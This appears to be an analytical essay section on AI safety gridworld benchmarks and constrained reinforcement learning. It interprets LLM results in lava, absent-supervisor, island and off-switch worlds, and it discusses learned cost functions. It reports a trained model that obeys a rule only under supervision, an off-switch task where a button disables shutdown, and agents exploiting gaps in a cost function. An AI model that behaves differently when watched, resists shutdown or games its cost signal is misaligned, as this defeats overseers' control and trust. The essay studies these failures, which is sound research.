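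The estimates in the last column assume that a success scores about 40 and a failure between −50 and −57. Wandering until time runs out scores −50 and an early fall scores −55, so for three of the models the average does not show which kind of failure occurred. The exception is Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which averaged below −56 with hardly any spread in four of its five sets of 20 episodes. Only a fall can bring a score below −50, so the model walked into the lava in practically every one of those episodes.

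This world tested whether the models could find a route on an unfamiliar map. Çağatan and Zhao call it a test of distributional shift, but these models had never trained on the original layout, so the new one was not a shift for them.

GPT-5-mini's written reasoning suggests that it often misread the map. In one successful episode, it went down, passed below the lava and turned up only after passing the last lava cell. In a failed one, it took the same route but turned up too early. Its reasoning placed it directly below the clear gap to the right of the lava, but there was lava above it. The model recognized the lava and planned a route around it, but miscounted the columns.

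Two episodes are too few to show how many of the falls had this cause. Adding row and column numbers to the board would test this directly. If most of the falls then disappeared, the models had been misreading the board. If a model named the correct column, said there was lava above and moved up anyway, it would be disregarding the danger. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well read such boards better.

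In the absent supervisor world, crossing the yellow tile reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The results at first seem to be clearer evidence of disregard for the safety constraint. All four models scored higher on reward than on performance. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 on reward and 13.4 on performance, and Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as systematic violation of the constraint.

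But nobody had told the models that the tile carried a penalty, and the prompt did not show them their reward. They took the shortcut across it whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that crosses in every episode loses 30 points of performance each time but 30 points of reward in only about half the episodes, so its average reward is about 15 points above its performance score. The four gaps were between 13.5 and 17.1, which is consistent with the models not knowing about the penalty.

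Training on the reward changed this for one model. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a performance score of about 25. The gap is again 15 points, so only the level of reward distinguishes this opportunistic agent from the ignorant one. An agent that crossed every time could earn at most about 30, so this one must have learned to avoid the tile under supervision and cross it otherwise, as A2C and Rainbow did in 2017. The word "disregard" seems fair here, at least towards the supervisor's rule.

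Both faults occur together in island navigation. The smaller models mistook water for the goal during training, probably because both end the episode. Walking into the water after two steps scores about −2, while wandering safely for 50 steps scores −50. Drowning therefore earned a higher reward than wandering, so training reinforced the mistake. In one training run, a 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and reached nearly the maximum return, but in other runs it did not.

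A good score can also come from a misreading. In another of the worlds, a tile on the way to the goal shuts the agent down with 50 per cent probability, and the agent can press a button to disable the mechanism. The designers want it to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high performance score of 41.3, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. It did not know it was being shut down, so it did not resist, and its score is no reason to expect the same behaviour from a model that understands the button.

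### Who defines the cost?

In all these benchmarks, the designers have already decided what counts as dangerous and written it into the program. The cost signal is correct by definition, and the agent receives it at every step of training. Outside the benchmark, a designer has to write or learn that signal first. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that should move a box without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people. They consider listing every such constraint laborious and brittle.

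Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints move the problem of specifying what people want into the cost function without solving it. Constraints are proposed because it is hard to write a reward function that captures everything the designer wants, but mistakes in the cost function can also make an agent unsafe. In PointGoal1, for example, the cost function doesn't penalize hitting the only vase, so an agent with a perfect safety score may still break it.

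Ray and colleagues reply that designers need not write the cost function by hand. Researchers already train reward functions on human judgements, for instance by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, and the same techniques can produce a cost function. They also conjecture that keeping costs separate would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer. A reward function for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Separating what the agent should do from what it must not do also narrows the search, so a learning algorithm usually needs less data.

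The first part of the reply is sound, since people can teach a cost function by example. But a learned cost function can fail in a new setting just as a policy can. Suppose a robot can increase its return by taking any of 50 shortcuts through dangerous areas, and the learned function assigns a cost to 49 of them. Training an agent to maximise return rewards it for finding the fiftieth and using it in every episode. If it does, its measured cost will be zero. Leike and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for rewards, where an agent exploits small errors in a learned reward function in situations for which people have given too little feedback.

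The conjecture about transfer is plausible for broad rules and less so for details. "Do not strike a person" applies to both a warehouse robot and a robot that helps patients out of bed, but the second has to touch people to do its job. A cost function trained in the warehouse might treat every lift as a collision. A cost function trained on lidar readings also could not process images if the new robot used cameras. Ray and colleagues did not test the conjecture in their experiments, where the simulator supplied every cost.

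It is still reasonable for a benchmark to use correct costs, because an algorithm that cannot keep to a limit with a perfect signal is unlikely to do so with a learned one. But a designer also has to specify the costs, and a good score does not show how errors in that specification would affect safety. A benchmark could test this by training the agent on a cost function learned from a limited number of labelled examples, then measuring its safety with the true one. The difference between the agent's costs under the two functions would show how much harm comes from errors in the specification.

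### The case for simple tests

Leike and colleagues argue that small environments are useful because they make learning easy and leave few explanations for a failure other than the problem being tested. A failure can be informative even though, as they warn, a pass cannot rule the problem out.

Passing a small test can be much weaker evidence about an algorithm's safety in real use than failing it. Suppose half of all candidate algorithms would be unsafe in real use, and that half of the unsafe ones fail the test, along with a tenth of the safe ones, which fail for some unrelated reason. An algorithm that fails then has an 83 per cent chance of being unsafe, while one that passes still has a 36 per cent chance, down from 50.

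The advantage depends on how rarely safe algorithms fail. If four in ten failed, perhaps because they miscounted columns in a grid of characters, a failure would raise the chance that an algorithm is unsafe only from 50 to 56 per cent. The language models' falls in lava world are good evidence that these models could not reliably navigate a board drawn in text, but they don't show much about how the models would treat a danger they had located correctly. The same failure is better evidence of how A2C and Rainbow handle change, because they received the board as a table of numbers and had a million steps to learn to read it.

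A pass also means less when a task tests a different ability from the one its designers intended. Island navigation was designed to test safe exploration. The four untrained language models did almost perfectly, but they did no learning there, so their returns show that they could find a safe route on a visible map but don't show whether they could explore an unfamiliar island safely.

Passing a benchmark is even weaker evidence when developers have tuned their agents to it. Leike and colleagues say that an agent trained using the hidden performance function would not count as progress, and they want solutions that also work in other environments. Testing agents on new layouts and on kinds of danger the developers have not seen helps with this problem.

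For more confidence, they recommend combining tests with interpretability, which studies how a network reaches its decisions, and with formal verification, which proves that a system has some property. Both have limits. The proof for Yun and colleagues' quadrotor covers every state in its mathematical model, including many that no test episode would reach. Somebody still has to check that the real quadrotor behaves like the model.
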